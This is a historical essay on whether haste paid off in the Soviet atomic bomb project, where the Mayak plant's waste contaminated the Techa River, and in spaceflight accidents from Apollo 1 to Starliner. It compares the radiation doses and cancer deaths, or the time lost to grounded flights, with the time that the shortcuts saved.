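Some accounts date the start of construction to late 1945, when planners chose the Mayak site, but Standring, Dowdall and Mehli (2008), in *Mayak Health Report*, date the building work from May 1946. Kate Brown's *Plutopia* (2013) describes a workforce that included Gulag prisoners, soldiers and deported ethnic Germans. The Soviet state also used forced labour on projects with no urgent deadline, so haste does not explain the practice, but forced labour let managers impose a pace that free workers might have refused.

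Mayak's first reactor started in June 1948. A chemical plant delivered the first plutonium concentrate in February 1949, and by August a third plant had converted it to weapons grade. The bomb closely copied the American one used at Nagasaki, whose design Klaus Fuchs had passed on from Los Alamos. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that without such intelligence the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952.

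### What the hurry did to the workers

Early in 1949 corrosion forced the operators to shut down the reactor for about two months. The country had too little uranium for a second load of fuel, so workers retrieved the damaged fuel for reuse and received heavy doses of radiation in the process.

Radiation doses are measured in millisieverts (mSv), which account for how harmful each kind of radiation is. Most people receive 2 or 3 mSv a year from natural sources, and the international limit for nuclear workers is now an average of 20 mSv a year. According to Standring and colleagues, the average worker at the reactor received 936 mSv from external radiation in 1949, about 47 times today's annual limit. In 1950 and 1951, more than 30% of the workers there received over 1,000 mSv a year. The average dose at the chemical plant stayed above 700 mSv a year from 1949 to 1953.

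Autopsies of 120 workers from the chemical and plutonium plants found an average of 4.1 kilobecquerels of plutonium in their bodies. More than half had less than 1.5, so a minority must have had far more than the average.

Managers knew of the danger. The plant had radiation standards from 1948, and workers wore film badges that recorded their doses. But the emergency conditions continued after the 1949 bomb test, and Mayak did not bring external doses down to 50 mSv a year until 1957.

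### Waste in the Techa

To extract plutonium, workers dissolved the used reactor fuel in acid, which left a liquid containing nearly all the radioactive by-products. Mayak kept the most concentrated waste in tanks. It had no working way to treat the much larger volume of less concentrated waste, so it released it through two ponds into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from.

Between 1949 and 1956 Mayak discharged more than 100 petabecquerels (PBq) into the river. One PBq is a million billion radioactive decays a second. The waste included about 12 PBq of strontium-90, which the body stores in bone because it resembles calcium, and 13 PBq of caesium-137. About 98% of the total entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951, after the first bomb was tested, so at most 2% can have come from making it. Regular monitoring of the river began only in 1951, so the monthly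 figures are reconstructed, but they would have to be badly wrong for most of the discharge to have come before the test.

In 1950 about 23,500 people lived in 41 villages downstream of Mayak, and nobody told them what was in the water. Officials banned use of the river water at Metlino, the nearest village, in August 1951, and dug wells in the others in 1953 and 1954 (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023, *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*). They moved about 7,500 people away between 1953 and the early 1960s. Average doses in the evacuated villages ranged from 35 to 1,700 mSv, and most residents had received most of their dose before they left. Russia did not pass a law to compensate them until 1993.

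### The explosion of 1957 and the dust of 1967

The tanks of concentrated waste needed constant cooling, because radioactive decay heated their contents. In September 1957 the temperature controls on one tank failed and it was no longer cooled enough. The water boiled away, the nitrate salts left behind heated to more than 330°C, and on 29 September the tank exploded. About 90% of the radioactivity fell close to the tank. The wind carried the rest north-east over an area about 300 km long and 30 to 50 km wide.

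The authorities evacuated the three nearest villages within two weeks. They moved about 9,000 other people between eight months and two years after the explosion. Soviet officials kept the accident, usually named after the nearby town of Kyshtym, secret for three decades.

From late 1951 Mayak sent much of its liquid waste to Lake Karachay, a small on-site lake with no outlet. In the dry spring of 1967 the wind blew contaminated sediment from the exposed lake bed up to 75 km away.

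| Event | Radioactivity that left the site | People in the affected area | Doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techa discharges, 1949–56 | more than 100 PBq | about 28,000 | averages of 35 to 1,700 mSv in evacuated villages |
| Tank explosion, 1957 | 74 PBq | 270,000 | average of 570 mSv to the bone marrow in the three nearest villages |
| Karachay dust, 1967 | 0.02 PBq | 41,500 | average of 13 mSv for the 4,800 people living closest |

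The 270,000 people include everyone living where strontium fallout was at least twice the level left by nuclear tests worldwide, so most of them received small doses.

The rush to test a bomb by 1949 is partly to blame for the contamination of the Techa River. Planners opened a plant that could not deal with its own waste, and the plant then released that waste into the river during the race to build up a stockpile. The 1957 explosion is much less closely linked to the first bomb, because the waste in the tank was only about a year old and managers had had eight years to improve the cooling system. Storing waste in tanks was also safer than putting it in the river.

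The dust storm came eighteen years after the test. The plant kept discharging waste into the lake long afterward, including about 50 PBq in 1994, according to Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009), in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*. Several generations of managers made that decision, and few of them had a deadline to meet.

### Counting the cancers among the villagers

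The main evidence on the villagers comes from the Extended Techa River Cohort, 29,873 people born before 1950 who lived near the river at some time between 1950 and 1960. Researchers traced deaths and their causes, estimated each person's dose, and compared people with higher and lower doses. In *The Techa River Cohort*, Kossenko, Thomas and colleagues (2005) list strengths including more than 50 years of follow-up, the inclusion of both sexes, and a large share (40%) of members first exposed before age 20. They also acknowledge that some people moved away and were hard to trace, and that some causes of death are missing.

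Krestinina, Preston and colleagues (2005), in *Protracted Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality in the Extended Techa River Cohort*, found that each gray of radiation raised the risk of dying from a solid cancer, meaning any cancer other than those of the blood, by 92% (95% confidence interval 20% to 170%). The gray measures the energy that tissue absorbs, and for most of the radiation from the Techa one gray equals 1,000 mSv. The risk of dying from leukaemia rose by 420% per gray (95% confidence interval 120% to 1,300%).

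Most people received far less than one gray. The researchers attributed about 46 of the 1,842 solid cancer deaths (2.5%) and about 38 of the 61 leukaemia deaths (63%) to radiation.

These estimates depend on doses that nobody measured at the time. Shishkina and colleagues describe how researchers reconstructed them from later measurements of strontium-90 in residents' bodies and teeth. The researchers worked out how much people in two reference villages had taken in each year and scaled the result to other villages. They then added radiation from the riverbank, based on old readings and surveys of how long people spent there. Their computer model produces 1,500 possible dose histories for each person. The true bone marrow dose has roughly a one in three chance of being less than a third or more than three times the central estimate. Many of the errors are shared, so adding more people to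 the study doesn't average them away. For example, if the intake estimate for a reference village is too high, so are the doses of everyone scaled from it.

Longer follow-up has supported a link with cancer but has not made the estimate much more precise. Schonfeld, Krestinina and colleagues (2013), in *Solid Cancer Mortality in the Techa River Cohort (1950–2007)*, again found a raised risk based on 2,303 deaths, but the confidence interval was wide. Davis, Krestinina and colleagues (2015), in *Solid Cancer Incidence in the Techa River Incidence Cohort*, found that oesophageal cancers accounted for part of the effect on new cases. Excluding them lowered the estimated increase in risk to 63% per gray, but the link remained.

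In a 2024 workshop presentation that had not been peer reviewed, Dale Preston, a statistician who has worked on the study since the 1990s, estimated that the risk of dying from solid cancer rose by 60% per gray, with an interval from 18% to 107% (Preston, 2024, *Mortality and Cancer Incidence in the Techa River and 1957 Accident Cohorts*). The estimate covers 47,950 people exposed to radiation from the Techa River, the 1957 explosion or both. At their average dose of 0.037 gray, it implies that radiation caused about 80 of the group's 3,783 solid cancer deaths, with a range of 25 to 145. The evidence is weaker for the 1957 explosion alone, because the link between radiation and solid cancer loses statistical significance when researchers exclude people who had also lived on the Techa.

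*Lung cancer mortality risk in the South Urals Population Exposed to Radiation* (Mikryukova, 2025), the newest published follow-up, reports 925 lung cancer deaths among 62,592 people up to 2020 and attributes about 32 of them (3.5%) to radiation. The lower end of the confidence interval is a 1% increase in risk per gray, so the result only just excludes no effect. Smokers in the group died of lung cancer at four times the rate of non-smokers.

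### The workers, and a disagreement about slow exposure

Mayak's workers received much higher doses, so the harm is easier to detect. *Radiation effects on mortality from solid cancers* covers 25,757 people who started work there between 1948 and 1982. It examines the 1,825 deaths by 2008 from cancers outside the lungs, liver and bones, the organs where plutonium collects. According to the review *Radiation dose rate effects*, the risk in this study rose by 16% per gray of external radiation. At an average dose of roughly 0.4 gray, that would mean radiation caused about 110 of these deaths.

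Plutonium caused additional cancers. Researchers have counted 930 lung cancer deaths in the workforce, and a gray from plutonium in the lungs raised the risk many times more than a gray of external gamma rays. According to *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers*, one earlier analysis found that a gray from plutonium raised the risk of dying from liver cancer by 260% in men and 2,900% in women, though only 26 deaths had usable plutonium doses. Georgetown Lombardi's *Rate of Rare Liver Cancer High Among Russian Nuclear Workers, Particularly Women* (2025), a university press release, reports unusually high rates of angiosarcoma, a very rare liver cancer, among the women.

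The studies of villagers and workers differ on whether radiation is less harmful when people receive it slowly. *Radioepidemiological studies in the Urals* (Akleyev, 2021), written by the head of the institute that runs the village studies and two colleagues, argues that slow exposure causes as much cancer per gray as the sudden exposure at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that international guidance therefore underestimates the risk by half. But the workers' figure of 16% per gray is only about a third of the matching figure for the Japanese survivors, 46%. The villagers' results are closer to the survivors', whose matching figure for solid cancer deaths is about 50% per gray. However, the villagers' interval from the 2024 workshop, 18% to 107%, also includes half that figure, which is roughly what the guidance assumes for slow exposure, so the village data are too imprecise to establish that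 the guidance is wrong.

More data may not settle this soon. The United States helped pay for these studies from 1994 but ended its support after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and many results are still unpublished (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025, *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals*). Since the end of 2005, a Russian privacy law has also stopped researchers from following workers who moved away from the plant's town (*Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*).

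### What the 1949 date was worth

The argument for Soviet haste is that the bomb prevented an American attack. People who worked on the project later recalled Stalin saying that if the bomb had come a year or eighteen months later, one would probably have been used against the Soviet Union. The source is weak, but the remark gives a specific length for the delay that Soviet leaders supposedly considered too dangerous.

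The fear had some basis in American war plans. Trojan, a plan of late 1948, called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The United States had about 50 bombs that year and about 170 in 1949. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that such an attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

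These were plans for responding to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, though Soviet leaders could not be sure of that. Some American officers did favour striking first. The government rejected the idea in a secret policy paper in April 1950, and that September the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, after he publicly called for it.

Holloway argues that Stalin did not expect war in the near future and worried more that the Americans would use their monopoly to extract concessions. Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) shows how little each side knew about the other. The Soviet government kept its test secret, but American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. The Soviet news agency replied that large construction blasts were under way and that the country had possessed the atomic weapon since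 1947. A government trying to deter an attack would normally want its enemy to know about its bomb, but Soviet leaders may have feared that revealing a programme with almost no bombs would invite an attack.

The first test gave the Soviet Union little ability to retaliate. Western estimates put its arsenal at about five bombs in 1950 and 25 in 1951, and its bombers could not reach most American cities and return. If the test protected the country in that first year, it did so mainly by making American leaders unsure how many bombs the Soviets had.

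The early test also had drawbacks for Soviet security. In January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would continue work on the hydrogen bomb, and by 1952 the country had more than 800 atomic weapons, though some of that expansion was already planned. A Soviet record of Stalin's talks with Kim Il Sung in the spring of 1950 lists the Soviet bomb among the reasons to expect that the Americans would stay out of a war in Korea. The United States intervened, and the war killed two to three million people. The Communist victory in China probably influenced Stalin more than the bomb did, but a later test might have made him more cautious.

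### What a delay would have cost

If building proper waste storage had delayed the first test until 1950 or 1951, the Soviet Union would still have ended the American nuclear monopoly earlier than Washington expected. In July 1949 the CIA's best guess for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The American government therefore believed it had about four years in which it could attack before losing its monopoly, and it was not preparing to do so.

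The Soviet Union would have been in the most danger without a bomb in the winter of 1950–51, after China entered the Korean War and Truman said publicly that using the atomic bomb was under consideration. American leaders held back partly because their allies objected and partly because they wanted to save their bombs for a war in Europe. The few Soviet weapons may also have influenced them, but nobody can show how much.

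Soviet officials in 1946 could not have known any of this, and a count of lives makes their haste look reasonable. The studies suggest that radiation from Mayak caused some hundreds of cancer deaths. Even if it caused 1,000, and an American attack would have killed 2.7 million people, the Harmon committee's figure, haste would have reduced expected deaths if delay raised the chance of an attack by more than 1,000 ÷ 2,700,000, or about 0.04 percentage points. Stalin could easily have believed that delay would raise the risk by more than that.

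Officials could have avoided most of the harm to the villagers without delaying the bomb. Almost all the discharge to the Techa came after the first test in 1949, and it fell sharply once the plant began using Lake Karachay, which already existed. The lake was a bad place for the waste, and in 1967 wind blew radioactive dust from its dried shore, but using it kept most of the waste out of the villagers' drinking water. Slower reprocessing in 1950 and 1951 would have meant fewer bombs in those years, a real military disadvantage but a smaller one than having no bomb.

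Hanford shows that a plant built in a hurry could discharge far less of the most dangerous waste than Mayak did. Its builders took about 21 months from breaking ground to extracting plutonium, against about 33 at Mayak, and in that time they also built underground tanks for the waste. Hanford's reactors did release a great deal of radioactivity into the Columbia River in their cooling water, perhaps more in total than Mayak put into the Techa. But most of it decayed within days, and the Columbia carries hundreds of times as much water as the Techa. An American reconstruction estimated that the most exposed people downstream received about 15 mSv from the river over several decades, less than half the average in the least exposed of the evacuated Techa villages. Hanford released about as much iodine from its chimneys as Mayak did. The Soviet Union was also poorer than the United States and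 had just lost some 27 million people in the war, so building tanks for all of Mayak's waste would have been a heavier burden.

Digging wells for 41 villages in 1949 would have cost much less and would not have slowed the plutonium plant, but officials would have had to give the villagers some reason to stop using the river. The villagers took in about 95% of their strontium between 1950 and 1953, mostly in river water, and strontium accounted for most of the radiation dose to their bone marrow.

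## Spaceflight accidents that cost more time than haste had saved

Mayak's waste harmed people living nearby without delaying the bomb, but a spaceflight accident usually stops the programme, so historians can measure the delay to the day. The time that haste had saved is much harder to estimate, and for two of the four best-known accidents nobody can do it.

### Apollo 1

On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire while rehearsing a countdown in an Apollo capsule on its launch pad in Florida. The rocket held no fuel, but technicians had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and ordinary materials burn fiercely in those conditions. The cabin burst about fifteen seconds after the crew first reported the fire. Its inner hatch opened inwards, against the pressure, and took at least 90 seconds to open even in good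 conditions.

The Apollo 204 Review Board, NASA's official inquiry, never identified the exact source of the fire. *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch site, quotes the board's conclusion that the most probable cause was a minor fault in equipment or wire insulation. The launch site's safety office gave more weight to the finding that the organisations running the test had failed to identify it as hazardous. According to NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary*, neither the agency nor its contractor realised that the conditions were "extremely hazardous", so they had not closely restricted the flammable material in the cabin.

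If nobody recognised the danger, nobody could have weighed it against the schedule, so the test is a doubtful example of trading safety for speed. Haste did affect the capsule's condition. North American Aviation, which built it, delivered it in August 1966 with more than 100 significant engineering changes unfinished. That autumn Hilliard Paige, a manager at General Electric, warned Joseph Shea, who ran the Apollo spacecraft programme, about cabin fires. Shea answered that he thought there was enough margin to keep a fire from starting, but admitted that one would be a serious problem if it did. The launch was due on 21 February. No record shows how much time it would have added to finish the capsule first or to rehearse in ordinary air.

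Afterwards NASA replaced most of the flammable material, fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, and filled the cabin on the pad with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. The board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* warned against relying on the hatch, because a crew in space has nowhere to escape to. The next crewed flight was Apollo 7, in October 1968.

### Soyuz 1

Three months after the fire, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in the first crewed Soyuz. A second ship was to follow with three cosmonauts, dock with his, and send two of them across in spacesuits. No Soviet crew had flown for two years, while the Americans had flown ten Gemini missions.

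Asif Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), the standard history in English, describes three uncrewed Soyuz tests that failed before Soviet managers put a man in the next spacecraft. In November 1966 a Soyuz lost control in orbit and blew itself up on the way down. In December the escape rocket fired on the pad and set off an explosion that killed at least one person. In February 1967 a hole burned through the heat shield, and the capsule lost its air and sank through the ice of the Aral Sea.

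One of Komarov's two solar panels failed to open and his ship was hard to steer, so controllers cancelled the second launch and brought him down. On 24 April his main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve tangled, and he died when the capsule hit the ground. The official commission blamed air pressure that had squeezed the container. Boris Chertok, a senior engineer in the bureau that designed Soyuz, writes instead in his memoir *Rockets and People* that workers had baked the heat shield without covering the container, and the fumes left its walls sticky. On either account the second ship probably had the same defect, so the broken solar panel may have saved the second crew.

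The gaps between tests had ranged from two or three weeks to two months, so one more before a crewed flight would have taken perhaps two or three months. The next Soviet crew flew 18 months after Komarov's death. By the formula for net time gained, skipping a three-month test at the risk of an 18-month halt saves time on average only if it adds less than a one-in-six chance of an accident. After three serious failures in three attempts, the engineers had no good reason to believe the added risk was that low. Another test might not have found the parachute fault, though, because parachutes had worked on two of the earlier capsules and Chertok thought workers had prepared those differently.

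### Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's boosters, and hot gas had leaked past some of these seals on earlier flights. On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F (12°C). Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, objected, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and Challenger took off the next morning at 36°F (2°C). A joint leaked, and the shuttle broke up after 73 seconds, killing its crew of seven.

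President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers to investigate. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* calls the decision to launch flawed and finds that the officials who made it did not know of the written advice or of the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference at which Thiokol gave way. NASA had been under pressure for years to fly more often. In 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990, although, according to the commission, the nine flights in 1985 had already strained the system. Congress and the White House had added to the pressure by wanting a reliable schedule at internationally competitive prices.

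Waiting for a warmer day would have delayed the launch by days, but the accident grounded the shuttle for 975 days. Counting only time, a week's wait was worthwhile if the cold raised the chance of losing the shuttle by more than 7 ÷ 975, or about 0.7 percentage points. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that working engineers put the ordinary risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. A manager who believed the lower estimate would have considered a week's wait a waste of time.

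Comparing a delay of a few days with the 32-month grounding after the Challenger accident is too harsh on NASA. Waiting for a warmer morning would have avoided that accident but not cured the fault, since gas had also got past the first seal at 75°F. By the summer of 1985 Thiokol was working on a stronger joint, and the shuttle flew five successful missions between August and the accident. The safer course may have been to stop flying until the new joint was ready, which could have taken a year or more. The shortcut therefore saved between a few days and many months, depending on whether one judges the decision to launch that morning or the decision to keep flying with the old joint.

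### Columbia

A piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch on 16 January 2003 and made a hole in the front edge of the shuttle's left wing. Hot gas entered the hole on re-entry on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up over Texas, killing all seven people aboard. Foam had come off the same part of the tank the previous October and dented a booster. Managers cleared the next flight anyway, and let the deadline for explaining the foam loss slip until after Columbia's launch.

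The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, under Admiral Harold Gehman, linked this to a target date in early 2004 for delivering a module called Node 2 to the International Space Station. Headquarters had distributed a screen saver that counted down the seconds. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Gehman as saying that, in interviews, every manager told his staff there was no schedule pressure and every worker told them there was a lot.

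Shuttles did not fly for nearly 30 months. When Discovery launched in July 2005, another large piece of foam came off and narrowly missed its wing, and NASA stopped flights for almost another year. Node 2 reached the station in October 2007, more than three and a half years late. Nobody can say how much time managers saved by continuing to fly in 2002, because they never established how long a repair would take. Some of their choices during the flight saved nothing, such as turning down engineers' requests for satellite photographs of the wing, which would have caused almost no delay.

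Schedule pressure soon returned. *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* describes how, three months before the next planned launch in 2006, NASA delivered a redesigned tank to the launch site before finishing its safety tests. The agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both formally opposed the July launch. Michael Griffin, the administrator, went ahead because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter on the space station, and the flight succeeded. Griffin may have been lucky, but unlike NASA's top managers in 1986, he had heard the objections, and he had a plan for the accident they described.

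### How long the flights stopped

| Accident | What managers skipped or accepted | Time this could have saved | Time to the next crewed flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1, January 1967 | Finishing the capsule before delivery; precautions for a hazardous test | Cannot be estimated | 20 months |
| Soyuz 1, April 1967 | Another uncrewed test | Perhaps 2 to 3 months | 18 months |
| Challenger, January 1986 | Waiting for warmer weather | Days | 32 months |
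| | Stopping to fix the joint | Cannot be estimated; possibly a year or more | |
| Columbia, February 2003 | Stopping to fix the foam | Cannot be estimated | 30 months, then 11 more after one flight |

In the two rows that allow an estimate, crewed flights were halted for many times longer than haste had saved. The table contains only accidents, so it shows how long the delay was when a gamble failed, but not how often gambles fail. The halt in crewed flights can also differ from the delay to the programme, because uncrewed flights continued. After the Apollo fire, NASA launched the Saturn V Moon rocket twice without a crew, and the Soviet Union docked two empty Soyuz ships six months after Komarov's death.

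### The N1 and the Saturn V

The first stage of the N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, had 30 engines, and engineers never fired the complete stage on the ground. A test stand for it would have been very expensive, and the programme was already about three years behind the American one. Engineers tested sample engines from each batch and installed others that had never run. The N1 failed on all four of its flights, between February 1969 and November 1972, each time before the first stage had finished its burn. The second rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad, and the third did not fly until nearly two years later. The government suspended the programme in 1974.

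NASA fired the five engines of the Saturn V's first stage together in April 1965, two and a half years before the rocket flew, and later tested every stage before launching it. During testing, a second stage burst in May 1966, and a third stage exploded in January 1967 because a supplier had welded a helium tank with the wrong metal. Either fault could have destroyed a rocket in flight. All thirteen Saturn Vs reached orbit, although some had serious engine trouble on the way.

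The missing test stand was not the only reason the N1 failed. The rocket had less money and a later start than the Saturn V, and six times as many engines to control. On the first flight, vibration broke a pipe and started a fire, a fault that a ground firing would probably have revealed. On the third, the engines' exhaust interacted with the surrounding air and made the rocket roll out of control, which a test on a stand might never have shown. Still, skipping the test stand saved the Soviet Union no time, because the rocket never worked.

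SpaceX has since shown that a company can learn by losing rockets, if it can afford to. In February 2023 it fired 31 of the 33 engines of its Starship booster on the ground at reduced power. In April it launched the whole rocket from a pad that lacked the water-cooled steel plate engineers were still preparing. The exhaust dug a crater under the pad, the rocket blew up, and the next flight came seven months later. Nobody was aboard, so the risk was mostly financial, but in January 2025 airliners had to divert around falling debris from a later flight.

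### Two bold steps that gained time

NASA took a shortcut in testing the Saturn V. Wernher von Braun's engineers had planned to fly the first stage with dummy stages on top and add working ones on later flights. In November 1963 George Mueller, who ran NASA's crewed programmes, ordered them to fly everything together from the start. He reasoned that a dummy stage would waste the flight if the stage below it worked, and would save only hardware if that stage failed. The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967 and the third carried astronauts. The first two flights were five months apart, so even two extra test flights at that pace would have pushed the July 1969 landing past President Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline. Von Braun later wrote that without Mueller's decision the landing could not have happened as early as 1969.

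This gamble risked money much more than lives, because no crew was aboard and each stage had already run on the ground. Apollo 8 put a crew in danger. In August 1968 the lunar module was late, and George Low, who had replaced Shea, proposed sending the Apollo 8 crew around the Moon without one. It would be the first crewed flight of a Saturn V, which had shaken violently and lost two engines on its second flight that April. NASA made its final decision only after engineers had traced those faults and tested the repairs on the ground, and after Apollo 7 had tried out the capsule in Earth orbit.

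Apollo 8 orbited the Moon on Christmas Eve 1968, and NASA dropped a planned test flight in high Earth orbit. The Apollo missions of 1969 flew about ten weeks apart, so dropping the test probably brought the landing forward by two or three months. The landing would have met the deadline anyway. The Soviet Union was a real rival for the flight around the Moon, having sent an uncrewed Zond capsule carrying tortoises around it in September. After another Zond lost its air and crashed in November, Soviet officials declined to put a crew in the next one, a caution they had not shown with Soyuz 1.

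Apollo 8's crew still accepted a large risk. They depended on one engine to leave lunar orbit and had no lunar module as a backup. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, its crew survived by sheltering in their lunar module. Investigators traced that explosion partly to heater switches that could not handle the voltage used at the launch site, and earlier Apollo ships had carried the same kind. The decision to fly Apollo 8 was much better informed than the decision to fly Soyuz 1, but nobody had studied the danger from those switches.

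### The R-16 explosion

The worst accident in the history of rocketry caused one of the shortest delays. In October 1960 Soviet engineers were preparing the first launch of the R-16, an intercontinental missile that burned corrosive, poisonous propellants. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted it to fly before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November. When faults appeared, his team repaired the missile on the pad with its tanks full, because draining it would have meant sending it back for overhaul. On 24 October a stray command started the second-stage engine above the full first stage. Estimates of the death toll range from about 75 to more than 120. Nedelin, who had been sitting on a chair near the missile, was among the dead.

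The next R-16 flew on 2 February 1961, 101 days after the accident, and the missile entered service that year. The fault was in the control system, and engineers could correct it quickly. The military wanted the missile as badly as before. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the inquiry, told the survivors that nobody would be punished, and the government kept the deaths secret for almost thirty years, so it faced no public demand for an explanation.

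So the length of a halt depends on the institutions as well as on the damage. If draining the missile would have taken a month, the repair was worth attempting, judged on time alone, at up to a 30% chance of the explosion, because 30 days ÷ 101 days is about 0.3. This calculation leaves out the roughly one hundred deaths, so it is useful only to someone who has already counted them separately.

### Did the fire make the landing possible?

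Several people who worked on Apollo have said that without the fire they would not have reached the Moon by 1969. Christopher Kraft, who directed flight operations, held this view, and Neil Armstrong said in a 2001 interview that the fire had given them "the gift of time" to fix the spacecraft and rethink their plans. If they are right, the 20-month halt did not delay the landing.

The fire's effect on the schedule depends on which part of the programme was holding up the landing. The lunar module was not ready to fly with a crew until March 1969, and the Saturn V's second stage was also late, for reasons unrelated to the fire. If both would have been late anyway, the capsule's 20-month delay overlapped with theirs, and the fire delayed the landing by much less than 20 months. Historians could test this by comparing each part's delivery schedule from late 1966 with its actual delivery date.

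The changes to the capsule are a second test of whether the fire helped the program. NASA had already planned an improved version for the Moon flights, called Block II, with a better hatch. Only improvements that managers had not planned, or would have rejected as too slow, can be credited to the fire. The strict limits on flammable materials probably qualify. Kraft's and Armstrong's memories are weaker evidence than the paperwork, because both men knew that the landing had succeeded, and both had lost colleagues whose deaths they would have wanted to mean something.

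The modest version of the claim, that NASA used the pause well and lost less than 20 months, is believable. But it supports the slower course. General Samuel Phillips, Apollo's programme director, had sent North American a severe review of its work in December 1965, so managers had grounds for a pause a year before the fire. A few months of deliberate repair in 1966 might have brought most of the same benefit without the deaths of the crew.

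### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for taking astronauts to the space station, offers recent evidence on schedule pressure. It launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station, and it temporarily could not move forward to dock. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters. NASA later sent the capsule home empty, and the astronauts, who had expected to be away about eight days, returned in a SpaceX capsule after 286 days. In February 2026 NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

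The thrusters had also failed on both uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. Tests before the 2019 flight had suggested that they could run hotter than engineers had qualified them for. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that, according to the investigators, NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem. Over the five years before that flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a scheduled launch. A nine-month repair never fits into a schedule like that, and each short delay makes it look harder to justify. In a summary quoted by SpaceQ (2026), the investigators wrote that being constantly close to launch "dictated a restrictive risk reduction initiative" and wore people out. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, spoke of more than 30 launch attempts and "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to WLRN's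 *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026).

The three root causes the investigators named were NASA's hands-off contract, weak systems engineering at Boeing, and a culture in the crew programme that put the success of its providers ahead of technical rigour. Schedule pressure was not among them. Staff who doubted Starliner felt NASA's desire to have two companies able to fly astronauts. One told the investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed" (Spaceflight Now, *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight*, 2026). Isaacman was criticising decisions made before he took over, so he had little to lose by being blunt. But NASA's Office of Inspector General also found in June 2026 that the agency had been overconfident in Boeing and had accepted unrealistic launch and test schedules.

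Flying a crew on Boeing's Starliner in 2024 saved no visible time. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing Starliner costly but cheaper for NASA than SpaceX switch, audit says* (2026) quotes the inspector general's finding that problems uncovered by flight tests since 2020 have added six years of delay. A ground test destroyed an empty SpaceX Crew Dragon capsule in April 2019, and SpaceX, which had a smaller contract, flew its first astronauts 13 months later.

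Starliner's next flight will carry only cargo, with changes to reduce the overheating. In February 2026 managers were still aiming for an April launch. In September NASA said that the flight could launch in December or January, and *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gives January 2027, which would be 31 months after the thrusters failed. Boeing will install redesigned thruster valves only after that flight. Flying before then mostly risks hardware, though the capsule still has to approach a station with people on board.

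NASA plans to put astronauts on the flight after that by 2028. By June, the teams had resolved 22 of the 28 anomalies from the 2024 flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026), which covered a meeting of the agency's safety panel. The space station is due to close in 2030, although Congress may extend it to 2032. On the current dates, Starliner will have two to four years to do the work there that NASA ordered in 2014.

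## Naval nuclear propulsion under Rickover

The US Navy built its first nuclear submarine to a schedule as tight as those behind the spaceflight accidents, and the Navy says that none of its reactors has ever had an accident. President Truman signed the law authorising the submarine, the *Nautilus*, in August 1950, and it left its dock in Groton, Connecticut, under nuclear power on 17 January 1955. Hyman Rickover, the engineering officer who ran the project, is the usual example of a manager who was both fast and careful.

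A reactor was attractive because it needs no air. Submarines of the time ran on diesel engines near the surface and, when deeper, on batteries that lasted hours at most speeds. A nuclear submarine could stay submerged for weeks.

Rickover's program faced no emergency comparable to those of 1940 or 1942. According to the U.S. Navy, Admiral Chester Nimitz had approved a report predicting nuclear submarines by the mid-1950s if nuclear power became available, but Rickover set the target date of 1 January 1955 himself. In February 1950 he told a congressional committee that the Soviet Union would probably build nuclear submarines too. The first Soviet one, K-3, did not sail under nuclear power until 1958. A year's delay would have done the Navy little harm, so it would have been hard to justify much extra danger to meet the date.

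### Building the ship before the reactor had run

The fullest account is *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), an official history. Rickover suggested the book and opened his files. He left Hewlett and Duncan free to reach their own conclusions, but they plainly admire him.

Engineers would normally have built a loosely arranged test reactor first, then a prototype of the propulsion plant, and finally a ship. Rickover skipped the test reactor. He had Westinghouse build a complete plant, the Mark I, in the Idaho desert, inside a section of submarine hull surrounded by a tank of water. Meanwhile Electric Boat, the shipyard in Groton, began building the submarine that would carry a near copy, the Mark II.

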